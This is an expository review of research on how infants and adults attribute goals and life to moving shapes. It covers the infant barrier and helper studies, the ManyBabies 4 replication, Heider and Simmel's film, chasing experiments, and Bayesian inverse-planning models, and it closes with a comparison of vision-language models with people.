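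In *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, Huang, He and Chiang (2025) showed 48 infants a circle that repeatedly jumped over an obstacle on its way to a toy. For some infants the circle launched itself, and for others a rod launched it, but the motion that followed was identical. The experimenters then moved the toy and put a new one in its old place. The infants looked longer when the circle went to the new toy, whichever way it had been launched.

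These three experiments are good evidence that infants of about a year can attribute a goal to something without seeing it start moving by itself. They don't quite show that infants attribute goals to things they regard as inert. In the 2007 experiment, the red circle flew to a different height for each column after what looked like the same knock, which an ordinary ball can't do. An infant who noticed this might conclude that the circle was steering itself, even though a knock had started it moving, and so attribute some internal power to it.

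### Do the cues add up?

Biro and colleagues also tested whether self-propulsion matters when the movement is ambiguous. Eighty-three twelve-month-olds saw the red circle travel straight across an empty screen to the blue one, as either an agent or a rolling ball might. In one group, the red circle moved as soon as the yellow one touched it. In the other, it moved half a second after the touch, so it seemed to set off by itself.

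In the test, the infants saw the circle jump over a new obstacle, bump into it, or hop when nothing was in the way. Neither group seemed surprised by the bump, though infants who thought the circle was trying to reach the blue circle should have been. Infants who had seen the delayed start looked longer at the hop than at the jump or the bump, while the other group looked about equally long at all three.

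So the delay changed how infants interpreted the movement, but it didn't lead them to the goal the researchers had in mind. Biro and colleagues suggest, after the fact, that infants could have seen the circle as trying either to reach the blue circle or to get away from the yellow one. An escaping circle has no particular reason to jump the obstacle. The researchers cite a strong correlation (r = 0.825) as a sign that individual infants were open to both goals. But both correlated measures, hop minus jump and hop minus bump, include looking time at the hop, so the expected correlation would be 0.5 even if the three looking times were unrelated and equally variable. The overall effect also came from only two of the six orders in which infants saw the tests. The study modestly supports the idea that self-propulsion makes goal attribution more likely.

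Each cue seems to make infants more likely to treat an object as an agent, but no single cue seems to be required. Younger infants seem to need more cues, and a humanlike body or a varied route can apparently make up for a missing cue. But the number of cues isn't all that matters. The 1995 control group saw a circle that started moving by itself, changed direction, and expanded and contracted in turn with another circle, yet the infants formed no expectation when its jump had no purpose.

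The strict efficiency account also has trouble explaining two results. Kamewari's box took an efficient route around an obstacle, and Woodward's rod went straight to a toy, yet infants did not attribute a goal to either. The rod's path may have been weak evidence of a goal, since a rolling ball also moves in a straight line, but the box result is harder to explain. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* concludes that infants appear to limit goals to "animate and animated entities". The launched circles can fit this conclusion, but only because "animated" can include almost anything that moves in a sensible way.

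### What ManyBabies 4 found

Much of this argument rests on small experiments, many of which found no effect in infants. A recent attempt to replicate a famous infant study shows why that matters.

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape that had eyes and tried, but failed, to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants then chose between these two characters, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Many people took this as evidence that babies judge others by how they behave.

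Lucca and colleagues (2025), in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, repeated the test through ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment to a common plan. They tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories and included 567 in the analysis. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.3% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, and 55.9% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other. If about half the infants were in each condition, the margin of error for each figure is roughly six percentage points, so a preference close to the 2007 result is very unlikely in this version of the task.

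The result weakens the claim that infants in their first year prefer helpers in the hill scene. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier studies estimated, is absent, or develops later. The result also weakens an indirect argument for early goal attribution. Infants can prefer a helper *as a helper* only if they understand that the climber is trying to get up the hill, so researchers could treat the preference as a sign of that understanding. The claw experiment in *Agency Attribution in Infancy* also starts from early preferences for helpers, which are now less secure.

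But infants who didn't choose the helper may still have understood the climber's goal and not cared who helped. ManyBabies 4 measured which character infants reached for. It did not test whether they expect agents to take efficient routes or to keep pursuing the same object, so its findings have little bearing on the barrier and reaching experiments.

ManyBabies 4 also does not rule out a preference for helpers in scenes other than the hill. Woo and Spelke (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals*, report positive results from four experiments that did not use the hill, with 136 infants and toddlers in all. Those samples were far smaller than the one in ManyBabies 4, as were the samples behind the original hill result.

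### How well have the barrier and reaching results held up?

Later studies have supported the barrier result more consistently than the hill result, though mostly with modified versions of the experiment. Research groups in Europe, Japan, Taiwan and the United States have found related effects with circles, boxes and people. In the original test, the efficient path was also the straight one, so infants might simply have expected agents to travel in straight lines. Liu and Spelke (2016) addressed this problem. Across three experiments with 60 six-month-olds, they found that infants also distinguished between curved paths by how efficient they were.

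One of their results fits poorly with the efficiency account. The infants expected efficient action even from agents that had acted inefficiently before, whereas the 1995 control group formed no expectation after seeing the pointless jump. The displays differed, which may explain the discrepancy, but it is still somewhat unclear how seeing an inefficient action affects infants' expectations.

Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019), in *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants*, extended the evidence to younger infants by testing 152 three-month-olds in five experiments. Their work and that of Woo and colleagues suggest that the reaching results don't depend on one display, although both sets of experiments came from the same Harvard laboratory. Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, in *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants*, measured imitation rather than looking times.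 An adult made a toy animal reach a place in an unusual way, either because a barrier blocked the easier way or for no visible reason. Infants copied the unusual action more often when nothing had forced it. This agrees with the barrier experiments, but the trouble Beisert and colleagues found with the head-touch version of rational imitation is a reason for caution here too.

Repeating an experiment with changes can show that an effect extends to new cases, but it also makes failures easy to explain away. When Kamewari's experiment with a box found no effect, Csibra changed the box's path and found one. He had a good reason for the change, and his explanation may well be right. But the same results could arise if both boxes had a similar, moderate effect and the first experiment happened to miss it.

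Experiments with small samples often miss real effects. If the true difference between two test scenes is half a standard deviation, a moderate effect in psychology, an experiment in which 24 infants see both scenes would detect it only about two times in three. With 16 infants, it would do so slightly less than half the time. Much of the evidence about which cues matter comes from comparing one small group that showed an effect with another that didn't. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* concludes that self-started motion is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to attribute goals, and notes that the data usually come from control conditions. The evidence that it is not sufficient depends on infants showing no effect, which can easily happen by chance in small groups even when the effect is real.

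The same problem affects the comparison between the self-launched and rod-launched circles. If Huang and colleagues divided their 48 infants equally, the experiment had only about a 40% chance of detecting a moderate difference between the groups. It supports the claim that infants can attribute a goal to a rod-launched circle, but it is much weaker evidence that how the circle is launched makes no difference.

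Larger samples would not settle whether simplified animations convey the abstract ideas that researchers intend, a question Kominsky, Lucca and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Simplicity and validity in infant research*. An adult who sees a circle jump over a rectangle readily thinks of the rectangle as an obstacle, but a baby may not. Control groups can rule out particular alternatives, such as a liking for curved motion, but they can't show that the infant interprets the scene as the experimenter describes it.

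Looking times are also weak evidence about whether infants see agency in degrees. Suppose that adding a second cue doubles the average difference in looking between the two test scenes. Every infant might have become more confident that the object had a goal, or twice as many infants might have attributed a goal to it while the rest attributed none. The average would be the same either way, and one or two noisy looks per infant are too few to tell which happened.

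## Why do moving triangles look like agents to adults?

Adults can say what they see in a film of moving shapes, so researchers don't have to infer it from looking times. But the words adults choose create another problem, which already appeared in the first experiment.

### The film of 1944

For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel filmed cardboard cutouts of a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc frame by frame on a sheet of lit glass. The film lasts about two and a half minutes, and the only other object in it is a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. The large triangle comes out of the rectangle and repeatedly strikes the small one while the disc moves inside. Later the large triangle follows the other two twice around the rectangle until they leave, then hits the rectangle's walls until they break.

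Three groups of undergraduate women watched the film twice. The 34 women in the first group were told only to "write down what happened in the picture". All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The exception wrote about a triangle entering a rectangle, but by the end she was calling the triangle "he".

The second group, of 36, was told to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and was asked questions such as what kind of person the big triangle was. Thirty-five described it with words like "aggressive", "mean" or "bully", and half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. These answers show how strongly movement can suggest one character rather than another. The evidence that viewers see characters unprompted comes from the first group, because the second had been told to see the shapes as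 people.

The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards and was also told to treat the shapes as people. All but two managed it, but their stories had little in common. In one, a prisoner escapes his executioner, and in another a husband and wife argue over a child.

Heider and Simmel thought that how viewers interpret a movement depends largely on which shape seems to start it. When a triangle and the door moved together, the motion itself didn't show which was pushing the other. Every viewer thought the triangle was moving the door, presumably because they had seen the triangles move alone but never the door. Similarly, a shape moving behind another could be chasing it or following its lead. In the forward film, almost everyone saw the large triangle as chasing, since it had just won a fight. In the reversed film, the large triangle moved in front, and only nine viewers clearly said which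 shapes had started the movement. Four said the other two shapes were chasing the large triangle, and five said it was leading them.

Viewers may sometimes have used words like "chase" because they were convenient. Heider and Simmel themselves used some "anthropomorphic" words in their summary of the film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. The viewers' descriptions are therefore good evidence of goal attribution but weaker evidence of perceived animacy.

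Many later researchers used the same film, so the effect might have depended on its peculiarities. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes a reproduction some 75 years later, in which 66 people watched 32 new colour films and wrote about them. They too described the shapes in social terms without prompting, though how much they did so varied greatly between people and between films. Because all the films were designed with social plots, the study could not show which movements were responsible. An earlier experiment that altered the original film had shown that movement mattered more than appearance. Removing visual detail from the shapes hardly affected viewers' descriptions, while breaking up the motion made viewers far less likely to describe anything alive.

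### A single dot that turns

Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman (2000) reduced the display to one white dot on a dark background. The dot moved in a straight line for 375 milliseconds, changed speed and direction at the same instant, and continued for another 375 milliseconds. Viewers rated how alive it looked. They gave higher ratings when the dot turned more sharply and when it moved faster after the turn.

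Tremoulet and Feldman's seven-point scale ran from "definitely not alive" to "definitely alive". With these labels, people rated how sure they were, so a middle score doesn't necessarily mean that the dot looked half alive.

One explanation for the ratings is that a dot that speeds up by itself seems to have a hidden source of energy. Tremoulet and Feldman tested this by replacing the dot with a small rectangle. When the rectangle turned to point along its new path, it looked more alive than the dot. When it kept its old orientation, most viewers didn't see it as alive, even though it followed the same path as the dot at the same speeds. So apparent energy can't be the whole explanation. Animals usually face the way they are moving, and viewers seem to expect the rectangle to do the same.

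*Perceiving animacy from kinematics* (Parovel, 2023) reviews other cues of this kind. In experiments by Paul Szego and Mel Rutherford, dots moving at a constant speed looked more alive if they were faster, even when the difference in speed was an illusion. Rising dots looked alive more often than falling dots of the same speed. Both findings make sense if viewers account for friction and gravity, since something that keeps its speed across a surface, or climbs, probably has its own source of power.

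Szego (2009), in *An Investigation into the Motion Cues Eliciting a Perception of Animacy*, also looked for a speed at which dots begin to look alive, like the boundary between blue and green. The results suggested that there is no such boundary and that the impression strengthens gradually with speed. Someone who has this impression can still think that everything is either alive or not.

Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, returned to the turning dot and added a second, still object. Ratings rose slightly when the moving dot seemed to be heading for the still object, as if for prey.

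The second object could also lower the ratings. Viewers tended not to see the turn as intentional or the dot as alive if the dot reached a still rectangle at the moment it turned, probably because a collision provides an outside cause and leaves less for an inner one to explain. Viewers don't seem to check the physics carefully, though, since the ratings stayed low even when the dot left the rectangle at an angle that a real bounce would not have produced.

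Timing and position therefore matter a great deal. In earlier experiments by Judith Stewart, viewers consistently saw an object as alive if it turned just before it would have hit something, started from rest, or went directly to a goal. They disagreed about many other movements that implied hidden energy.

Tremoulet and Feldman conclude that judgements of animacy correlate with judgements of intention, and that seeing something as alive may even require crediting it with some minimal mental capacity. Their ratings fit the first claim well but can't establish the second, because the two ratings would also correlate if people first saw the dot as alive and then assumed it had intentions.

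### The wolf that nobody notices

We also can't tell from ratings whether viewers are reporting an impression or reasoning about what such a dot would probably be. Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl (2009) therefore gave people a task with right and wrong answers. Several discs moved around a screen, and in some displays one of them, the "wolf", was chasing another, the "sheep". The discs looked identical, so people could detect the chase only from the motion.

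The researchers varied what they called *chasing subtlety*, the largest angle by which the wolf's heading could depart from a direct line to the sheep. At 0° the wolf always headed straight for the sheep, and at 30° it could veer up to 30° to either side. Parovel reports that people could not detect the chase at subtleties above 30°, even when the wolf was still closing in on the sheep.

If such a wolf is equally likely to take any heading within its limit, the average share of its movement that carries it towards the sheep is the sine of the limit divided by the limit in radians.

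| Chasing subtlety | Share of the wolf's movement that carries it towards the sheep | Time an aimless disc would head within the same limit by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | almost never |
| 30° | 95% | 17% |
| 60° | 83% | 33% |
| 90° | 64% | 50% |

A wolf with a subtlety of 60° loses only about a sixth of its progress to wandering, so it still catches sheep. When participants steered the sheep, such a wolf could catch them before they noticed they were being chased. A direct wolf is easier to spot and avoid, and one that wanders much more makes too little progress to be dangerous.

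People may miss the chase because aimless discs often head roughly towards the sheep too, as the last column shows. But this can't be the whole reason. A wolf with a subtlety of 60° always heads within 60° of the sheep, three times as often as an aimless disc. An observer who tracked one pair of discs perfectly would need only about five independent changes of heading to favour a chase by more than 100 to 1. People seem to respond to one thing heading almost straight for another, rather than to just any statistical link between two paths.

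*The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy* (Gao, Baker and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the difficulty to ordinary limits on attention and memory. In its model, the visual system searches the whole display at once for movement that looks goal-directed. A slower process then selects candidates and works out their intentions, but it may never examine a wolf that the first search missed.

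In *Chasing vs. Stalking*, Gao and Scholl (2011) tested how interruptions affect people's ability to detect a chase. Participants again steered the sheep, while the wolf alternated between pursuing it and either standing still, jiggling on the spot or moving at random. Only random movement made the wolf much harder to detect, and only when it came in long stretches. The total time spent chasing can't explain the difference, because the wolf wasn't pursuing the sheep while it stood still either. A wolf that pauses could still be stalking the sheep, but one that wanders for a long time seems to have no interest in it.

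People can also see a chase when there is none. In the "wolfpack effect", which Bownds (2010) describes on his blog, dart-shaped figures move at random but always point towards a disc, so they look as though they are hunting it together. The effect makes it harder for people to detect a real chase in the same display. When people steer a disc through the figures, they avoid the ones that point at it.

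The 30° limit may not apply to every kind of pursuit. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* points out that researchers have often used a simple "heat-seeking" wolf, which aims at the sheep's current position. An animal that intercepts its prey aims at where the prey will be, so it sometimes moves at a large angle to the prey's current direction from it.

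### Do the cues form a ladder?

Gao and Ning Tang sort the impressions that moving shapes give into four levels. The lowest is *rapid motion*, as when a dot darts across the screen. Next is *self-propulsion*, followed by *utility maximization*, in which something gets what it wants with the least effort, much as the efficiency principle requires. The highest is *intentional commitment*, in which it sticks to one goal when it could switch to another, like a wolf that keeps chasing the same sheep even when a different one strays closer.

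The levels are certainly ordered by how much viewers attribute to a shape. Someone who sees a committed wolf attributes many more internal states to the shape than someone who sees a fast dot. It is less clear that each level depends on the ones below it. If it does, removing a lower level should remove every level above it.

The door in Heider and Simmel's film supports this, because viewers never saw it move by itself and none of them treated it as a character. The infants who attributed a goal to a circle after seeing something knock it into motion are harder to reconcile with it, because they seem to have reached the third level without the second.

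Tang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of speed in *Perceiving Animacy 'Right Now'*. They showed people short clips at normal or half speed while the viewers were busy with a visual search, then asked a surprise question about what had happened. Some clips resembled the 1944 film and called for verbs such as "stalk" or "argue". In others, an agent moved among three food trucks, and viewers had to judge which truck it preferred. Slowing the clips made people worse at naming the social action but made no difference to how well they judged the preference. Apparently, people can still judge what an agent wants when it moves at half speed. However, the slowed clips still showed motion, and the two tasks differed in many other ways.

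The wolfpack figures are harder to fit into these levels. They move at random and so maximize nothing, yet they seem to share an intention. And if Tremoulet and Feldman are right that seeing life requires attributing a minimal intention, then the lowest level depends on part of the highest. The levels are a reasonable list of what viewers may attribute to a shape, but the evidence doesn't show that viewers have to go through them in order.

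### Seeing or concluding?

Heider and Simmel explain in a footnote that they use "perception" to mean any cognitive response to what reaches the senses. That includes both seeing a triangle as alive and quickly concluding that it behaves like something alive.

The effect is usually compared to a visual illusion. Two lines of equal length can look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after someone has measured them. Similarly, the triangles look alive even though viewers know they are cardboard. Small changes to the display also have large effects, while changes to what viewers have been told may have little. Winand Dittrich and Stephen Lea (1994) had people watch letters moving around a screen, with one letter stalking or following another. The instructions made very little difference to people's responses, but almost every change in the motion affected them.

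Parovel favours the perceptual view but warns that the impression of agency could be vivid and effortless without being perceptual, since many conclusions are too. A fluent reader, for example, can't look at a familiar word without grasping its meaning, yet the meaning isn't a visual property like colour. Performance on visual tasks is better evidence, because it depends less on what people choose to say. The wolfpack effect is especially useful because it makes people worse at the task they are trying to do. If they merely held the opinion that the darts were chasing the disc, they would have good reason to set it aside.

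Experiments on visual search count against the idea that the visual system detects every chase automatically. Some features, such as a single red dot among green ones, seem to stand out however many other things are on the screen, but a chase does not. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* reports that each additional object slowed the search for a chase twice as much as it slowed a search for objects of the same colour. It concludes that people find a chase by effortful search through parts of the display. This is compatible with the idea that people see a chase once they attend to it, just as they may have to search a crowd for a face that they then recognise at a glance.

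People also differ in how readily they see moving shapes as alive. In John Bassili's early experiments with two moving circles, viewers' ratings of animacy varied widely. Bai, Weisman and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing the supernatural* that how people perceive animacy in moving shapes is related to whether they report spiritual experiences. These differences are less surprising if people see similar things but differ in what they are willing to infer from them than if everyone merely reports the output of the same fixed mechanism.

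The dispute is partly about which impression needs explaining. The case for perception is good when a dart seems to be chasing something, because this impression depends on fine details of angle and timing and interferes with other visual tasks. The case is much weaker when a large triangle seems to be a jealous suitor. Viewers needed a plot to form that impression, and their stories disagreed when the plot was shown in reverse.

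### Viewers elsewhere, and autistic viewers

Most of these viewers were students in rich countries, who had grown up with cartoons. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2005) therefore compared German adults with Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They used a method that Philip Blythe and colleagues had developed, in which pairs of people at linked computers each steer a shape and act out chasing, fighting, courting or playing. Unlike the 1944 film, these clips have a right answer, because their makers were acting out a particular intention. Both groups identified the intentions well above chance.

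This is good evidence that people from very different cultures can read the same intentions from movement alone. But viewers had to choose from a list of intentions, so every answer implied that the shapes were acting on purpose. The study does not show that Shuar viewers would have described the shapes as alive if the researchers had just asked them what happened.

Some cues do depend on experience. Szego found that people who read only English judged an object moving right to be faster and more alive than one moving left at the same speed. People who also read a language that runs from right to left showed no such bias. Reading direction may affect how fast the object looks, which may in turn make it seem more alive.

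Studies of autistic viewers distinguish between recognizing simple goals and recognizing more complex mental states. Frances Abell, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith (2000) made films of two triangles that drifted at random, pursued simple goals such as chasing, or did things that make sense only if one triangle is thinking about the other's mind, such as tricking it. Autistic children used mental-state words for the last kind of film, but the states they named often didn't fit what the triangles were doing. In the same year, Ami Klin showed the 1944 film to autistic adolescents and adults of normal intelligence, who mentioned only about a quarter of its social elements.

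Neither result means that the shapes looked lifeless to these viewers. Someone can see one triangle chase another and not mention it, or see that a triangle is trying to do something but misjudge what. The people who made the films also set the standard of accuracy in such studies, and they are usually not autistic. Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) had autistic and non-autistic adults make triangle films to express particular mental states. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting the films made by autistic people, so at least some of the difficulty seems to come from a mismatch between how one group moves the triangles and how the other expects them to move.

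## Can the judgement be modelled as inference from efficient behaviour?

Viewers seem to interpret a triangle's movements partly by comparing them with the movements they would expect from something with a particular intention. *Inverse planning* turns that comparison into a calculation. It reverses the usual process of choosing actions to reach a goal, so the observer starts with what something did and asks which goal would have made those actions a good plan.

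### The calculation

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, based the calculation on Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, or how probable the observer thought the goal was before seeing the actions. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, or how probable the actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for every goal under consideration, then scales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, or how probable each goal is given the actions.

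Efficiency enters the model through the likelihood. An action has a higher value if it leaves the agent needing less effort to reach its goal. The agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), where exp is the exponential function and β sets how reliably the agent chooses high-value actions. The agent picks at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the route requiring the least effort when β is very large.

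This makes the efficiency principle less strict. The Premacks objected that a ball can turn two somersaults on its way over a barrier and still have a goal. In this model the somersaults are merely improbable, and the observer can still attribute the goal if nothing else explains them better.

Like the teleological stance, the model refers only to the action, the goal and the surroundings. It assumes that the agent knows where everything is, so it doesn't have to represent the agent's beliefs separately.

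### Aliens in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested the model against people's judgements about goals. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a circle move through a small maze with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The film paused partway, and they rated how likely each was to be the circle's goal.

A wall stood in the circle's way, and in some mazes it had a gap. When the wall was solid, going around it was the best way to both A and B, and people rated A and B about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, the best way to B was through it, and people who saw the circle go around anyway rated A nearly twice as likely as B. As in the infant barrier experiments, how the same movement was interpreted depended on the surroundings.

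In the second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, they watched complete paths to a goal and predicted which of two routes the circle would take from a new starting point. If the earlier paths had all detoured through the same spot, people expected the next one to go there too.

The researchers compared three versions of inverse planning with a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the circle last moved towards. The table shows how closely each correlated with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

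| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues point out that most of the paths led fairly directly to one goal, so every model made similar predictions about them. The models' predictions differed more for the mazes with a gap. Once the circle was past the wall, its last step could be equally good for reaching A or B, so the simple rule gave the two goals nearly equal ratings. People still favoured A because they took the earlier detour into account. These cases are better evidence for inverse planning than the difference between 0.96 and 0.97, which depends on how many such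 cases the researchers chose to include.

A weakness is that no single version fitted all three experiments, and the best-fitting value of β varied tenfold, from 0.5 in the second to 5 in the third. The researchers checked that the good fits did not depend on one exact setting. In each experiment, the version that best explained the circles' paths also best matched people's judgements. The researchers suggest that people use the same kind of reasoning to choose which sort of goal to consider, but they proposed this to explain results they already had.

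### Is there an agent at all?

The instructions told participants that the circles were intelligent aliens, so participants only had to judge each circle's goal, not whether it was an agent. A model of how people judge whether something is an agent must also include the hypothesis that it has no goal. Baker and colleagues outlined a model that would choose between intentional and other kinds of motion, but they did not test it in these experiments.

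This example uses invented numbers to show how such a model could work. A disc moves along a line between goals A and B, and each step takes it one unit closer to one goal and one unit further from the other. The value of a step is the negative of the distance left to the goal after that step, and β is 1. The observer starts with three equally probable hypotheses: the disc seeks A, seeks B or moves at random.

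A step towards A leaves the disc two units closer to A than a step away would, so a disc that seeks A steps towards it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881. A disc that seeks B steps towards A with probability 0.119, and a random one with probability 0.5. After three steps towards A, the likelihoods are 0.881³, 0.119³ and 0.5³, or about 0.683, 0.002 and 0.125. Dividing each by their total gives the second row of the table. The disc then takes one step back towards B.

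| | Seeks A | Seeks B | Moves at random | Seeks either goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it moves | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| After three steps towards A | 0.844 | 0.002 | 0.154 | 0.846 |
| After one step back | 0.560 | 0.010 | 0.430 | 0.570 |

An exact calculation therefore gives how confident the observer should be that the disc is an agent at all. The three steps forward raise that confidence, but the single step back lowers it below where it was before the disc moved. In a maze, the same step might be the only way around a wall, and it would then be evidence that the disc has a goal.

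The 0.570 is a degree of confidence that the disc has a goal, not a measure of how much of an agent it is, because under each hypothesis the disc either has a goal or doesn't. People could give graded answers in this way even if their concept of an agent had a sharp boundary.

However, β makes that boundary a matter of degree. If β were 0.1, a disc that sought A would step towards it only 55% of the time, and if β were 0, seeking A and moving at random would be the same. Someone has to decide how weak a tendency still counts as pursuing a goal, and watching the disc for longer won't settle that. Formal definitions of agency require a similar choice.

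The same approach can deal with Dennett's lectern, which supposedly wants to stay where it is. Suppose the lectern could stay put or shuffle one step left or right, with a value of 0 for staying and −1 for shuffling. With β at 1, a lectern that wanted to stay would do so about 58% of the time, while an inert one would always stay. After seeing the lectern stay put three times, an observer who began with even odds would put the probability of the desire at only 0.16. If β were very high, the two hypotheses would make nearly the same prediction, so seeing the lectern stay put would barely change the observer's odds. That fits Dennett's reply that the desire adds no predictive power.

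### What a goal is worth

Inverse planning in this form explains how an agent reaches a goal, but not why it chose that goal or whether the goal was worth the effort. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people assume agents weigh rewards against costs:

utility = reward − cost

On this account, people expect an agent to choose the plan with the highest utility, and to do nothing if every plan's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits. They then infer from the agent's actions what it likes and what it finds difficult. The proposal describes how people think others make decisions, which may differ from how others actually decide.

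Choosing something is stronger evidence of liking it when getting it takes more effort. Someone who climbs to the top shelf for an orange probably likes oranges a lot, while someone who takes one from the table in front of her may like them only a little. Refusing something is stronger evidence of not wanting it when getting it would take less effort. Turning down a biscuit within reach suggests a lack of interest in biscuits, but declining to walk a mile for one is little evidence of that.

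Young children seem to reason like this. In one experiment, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally close, then choose cookies when those were closer. The puppet had chosen each snack once, but the children realised that it preferred crackers. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers better than cookies, and a second liked both equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. The children picked the puppet that preferred crackers as the one that couldn't climb, although neither had tried.

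Two-year-olds also took effort into account when they judged how nice puppets were. One puppet could make a toy play music on the first try, while the other needed several attempts. When both refused to help a parent with the toy, the children judged the less competent one nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort. Liu and colleagues (2017) found that even ten-month-olds seem to infer how much an agent values a goal from how much effort it makes to reach it.

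This goes further than the teleological stance. Unlike a wall, which is part of the surroundings, a liking for crackers belongs to a particular puppet, so an observer who uses it to explain a choice is already close to attributing a desire.

The 2016 review also cites infants' preference for helpers and their imitation of the adult who switched on a light with her forehead. ManyBabies 4 has since weakened the evidence for the helper preference, and Beisert and colleagues had already cast doubt on the imitation finding in 2012. The experiments with older children don't depend on either finding.

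The proposal may also be too flexible, because some combination of costs and rewards will fit almost any behaviour. For example, a circle that jumps when nothing is in its way might enjoy jumping. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people normally assume actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when that assumption fails. If infants in the control group of the 1995 barrier experiment had decided that the circle liked jumping, they should have looked longer when it took the straight path, but they looked equally long at both scenes.

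### Where the possible goals come from

In the first two maze experiments, people could see every likely goal marked with a letter, but everyday observers have no such list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) points out that computational models of goal inference have assumed a small, fixed set of goals, which leaves open how people think of plausible goals in the first place.

Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give an example of a goal that is hard to anticipate. A friend pours fresh coffee from one cup into another, washes the empty cup, pours the coffee back, washes the second cup and repeats the routine. This makes no sense until the observer notices that the coffee is now cool enough to drink. The outcome suggests the goal, and the observer can then see that the routine was a good way to achieve it. Inverse planning can do the second step, but it needs a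 candidate goal first.

An observer whose list of possible goals is incomplete may also fail to recognise an agent. If the disc in the illustration were heading for an unlisted place C off to one side, the observer might attribute its movements to chance. Conversely, an observer who allows goals with enough intermediate stops can find a purpose in any path. Baker and colleagues address this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability.

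Even a complete list of goals would be difficult to use if the observer had to work out the best plan for each one. A beginner watching a chess grandmaster can tell that she is trying to win, though he could not have found her moves himself.

People also don't treat all possible goals as equally likely. In Woodward's reaching task, the toy and its place explain the first reaches equally well, so by Bayes' rule those reaches don't change the relative probabilities of the two goals. Adults nevertheless tend to favour the whole object. In an experiment from *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), adults watched videos modelled on Woodward's task and predicted what would happen next. In the animate version, 75 of 100 gave the answer that fits an object goal, as did 81 of 100 in the non-animate version, so this answer doesn't show that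 they took the moving thing for an agent.

The three-month-olds tested by Woo and colleagues had no such preference, so it probably develops later. A modeller can build the preference into the prior, but the formula doesn't explain where it comes from.

### Could simple cues do the same job?

A rule based on the last movement did almost as well as inverse planning in two of the maze experiments, so simple cues may be enough for many everyday judgements. Such cues seem less useful when several agents interact. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) models how people decide whether one agent is helping or hindering another. In the model, the observer assumes that each agent acts roughly rationally and takes the others into account. The paper reports behavioural evidence that favours this model over a simpler one based on perceptual cues.

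In the chasing experiments, though, people missed wolves that an ideal observer would soon have spotted. Gao and colleagues deal with this by keeping Bayesian inference but limiting the attention and memory available for it. That seems more realistic than assuming people run the full calculation on everything that moves. The evidence for inverse planning is strongest when people already take something to be an agent and need to work out its goal. It is weaker for perceived animacy, which can depend on a cue as simple as whether a rectangle points in the direction it is moving.

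### Do machines interpret the films as people do?

Researchers can also use moving-shape films to compare people with *vision-language models*, AI systems that process images or video together with text. For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 500 films in the style of Heider and Simmel's. In them, two agents of varying size and strength move around walls, push objects, and help or obstruct each other. A simulation assigned the agents' goals, so every film had a right answer.

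Two hundred people judged 100 of the films, choosing from 36 possible goals for each agent and deciding whether the two agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial. They correctly identified 78% of the goals and 89% of the relationships. They agreed closely with one another (the average judgements of randomly chosen halves of the group correlated at 0.92 for goals), which suggests that many of them made the same mistakes on some films.

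The researchers' own model, SIMPLE, combines inverse planning with a simulation of physics. It proposes a set of goals, relationships and strengths, simulates what would happen, and compares the result with the film. It then revises its proposal, focusing on the parts where the two differ. SIMPLE was the most accurate of the models they tested, and its answers were closest to people's. A version of inverse planning without detailed physics did worse overall, though it was good at recognising when two agents were ignoring each other.

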